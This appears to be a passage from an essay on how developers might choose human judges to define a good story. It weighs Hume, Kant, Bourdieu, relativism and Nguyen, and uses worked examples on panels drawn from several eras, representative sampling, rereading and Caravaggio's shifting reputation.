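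Judges from several periods can correct errors that a larger panel from one period can't. Suppose fashion leads all the critics of an era to misjudge the same 30% of works. A panel of a thousand critics from that era will still misjudge 30%. If fashions in different eras are independent, the majority verdict of three eras is wrong for about 22% of works, and that of nine eras for about 10%. A majority vote doesn't correct a prejudice that all nine eras share.

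One of Hume's own examples shows the value of waiting before judging a work. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since become a classic, and Addison now has far fewer readers. Hume was well read and completely confident, but by his own test he seems to have been wrong.

A new story has no such record, but developers could choose judges by testing whether they prefer little-known passages by authors whose work has lasted to forgotten work from the same period, though some of the forgotten work may be good too. Hume would doubt Porter and Machery's readers as judges of poetry because they rated AI poems above Shakespeare's, while a relativist would treat that rating only as a fact about what those readers like.

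### Are representative judges enough?

The views differ on whose judgments to collect and on whether those judges could be wrong.

| View | Whose judgments to collect | Could they be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | People who pass tests for the five marks | Yes, if they lack one of the marks |
| Test of time | Suitable critics from many periods | Yes, if a prejudice lasts |
| Kant | Anyone who judges the work at first hand | Yes, and agreement proves nothing |
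| Bourdieu | People from every class, with their backgrounds recorded | Only by some group's standard |
| Relativism | Each reader, kept separate | Not about their own considered taste |
| Nguyen | Readers who reach their own conclusions | Yes |

A simpler proposal is to define a good story as whatever a representative sample of readers prefers. An accurate poll would then be the only ground truth a developer needs.

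The developer still has to decide whom the panel represents. Suppose that 10% of readers enjoy horror and 80% of them prefer story A, while only 40% of everyone else does. Story A gets 8% + 36% = 44% of the general vote and loses, although it is clearly the better story for horror readers. Hume would side with the horror readers, because he thought a judge should take the standpoint of the audience the author had in mind. The developer has to choose between these panels based on a view about what the story is for, which a sampling method can't provide.

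The result can also depend on how many times people read the stories. Suppose 60 of 100 readers choose story A at first. A month later they read both again, and 20 of A's supporters switch to B while 5 of B's switch to A. Story A now loses 45 to 55. If the second vote reflects a better understanding of the stories, the first panel was wrong by its own later judgment, even if it was perfectly representative. Hume adds that many people who miss a fine detail enjoy it once someone points it out, so discussing the stories could change the vote again.

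Panels can therefore make mistakes even if no standard exists independently of all readers. A developer could treat the verdict readers reach after rereading and discussion as the target, and their quick first choice as a fallible estimate of it. This target is weaker than ground truth in mathematics, because different kinds of reader may settle on different answers. Discussion can also change minds through social pressure as well as through better reading, so each reader would have to vote again in private, and even then some would follow the most confident person in the room.

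The hardest case is a mistake that a whole period shares. Caravaggio fell out of favor in the mid-seventeenth century, and critics rediscovered him only in the early twentieth. A representative panel in 1750 might well have rejected his paintings, even after a second look. Someone who thinks representative judges can't be wrong has to say that the paintings were not good in 1750 and became good later without changing. A relativist can accept this, because the standard changed. Anyone who thinks the viewers of 1750 were missing something needs a standard other than a representative panel's judgment, and has to admit that today's readers may be missing something too.
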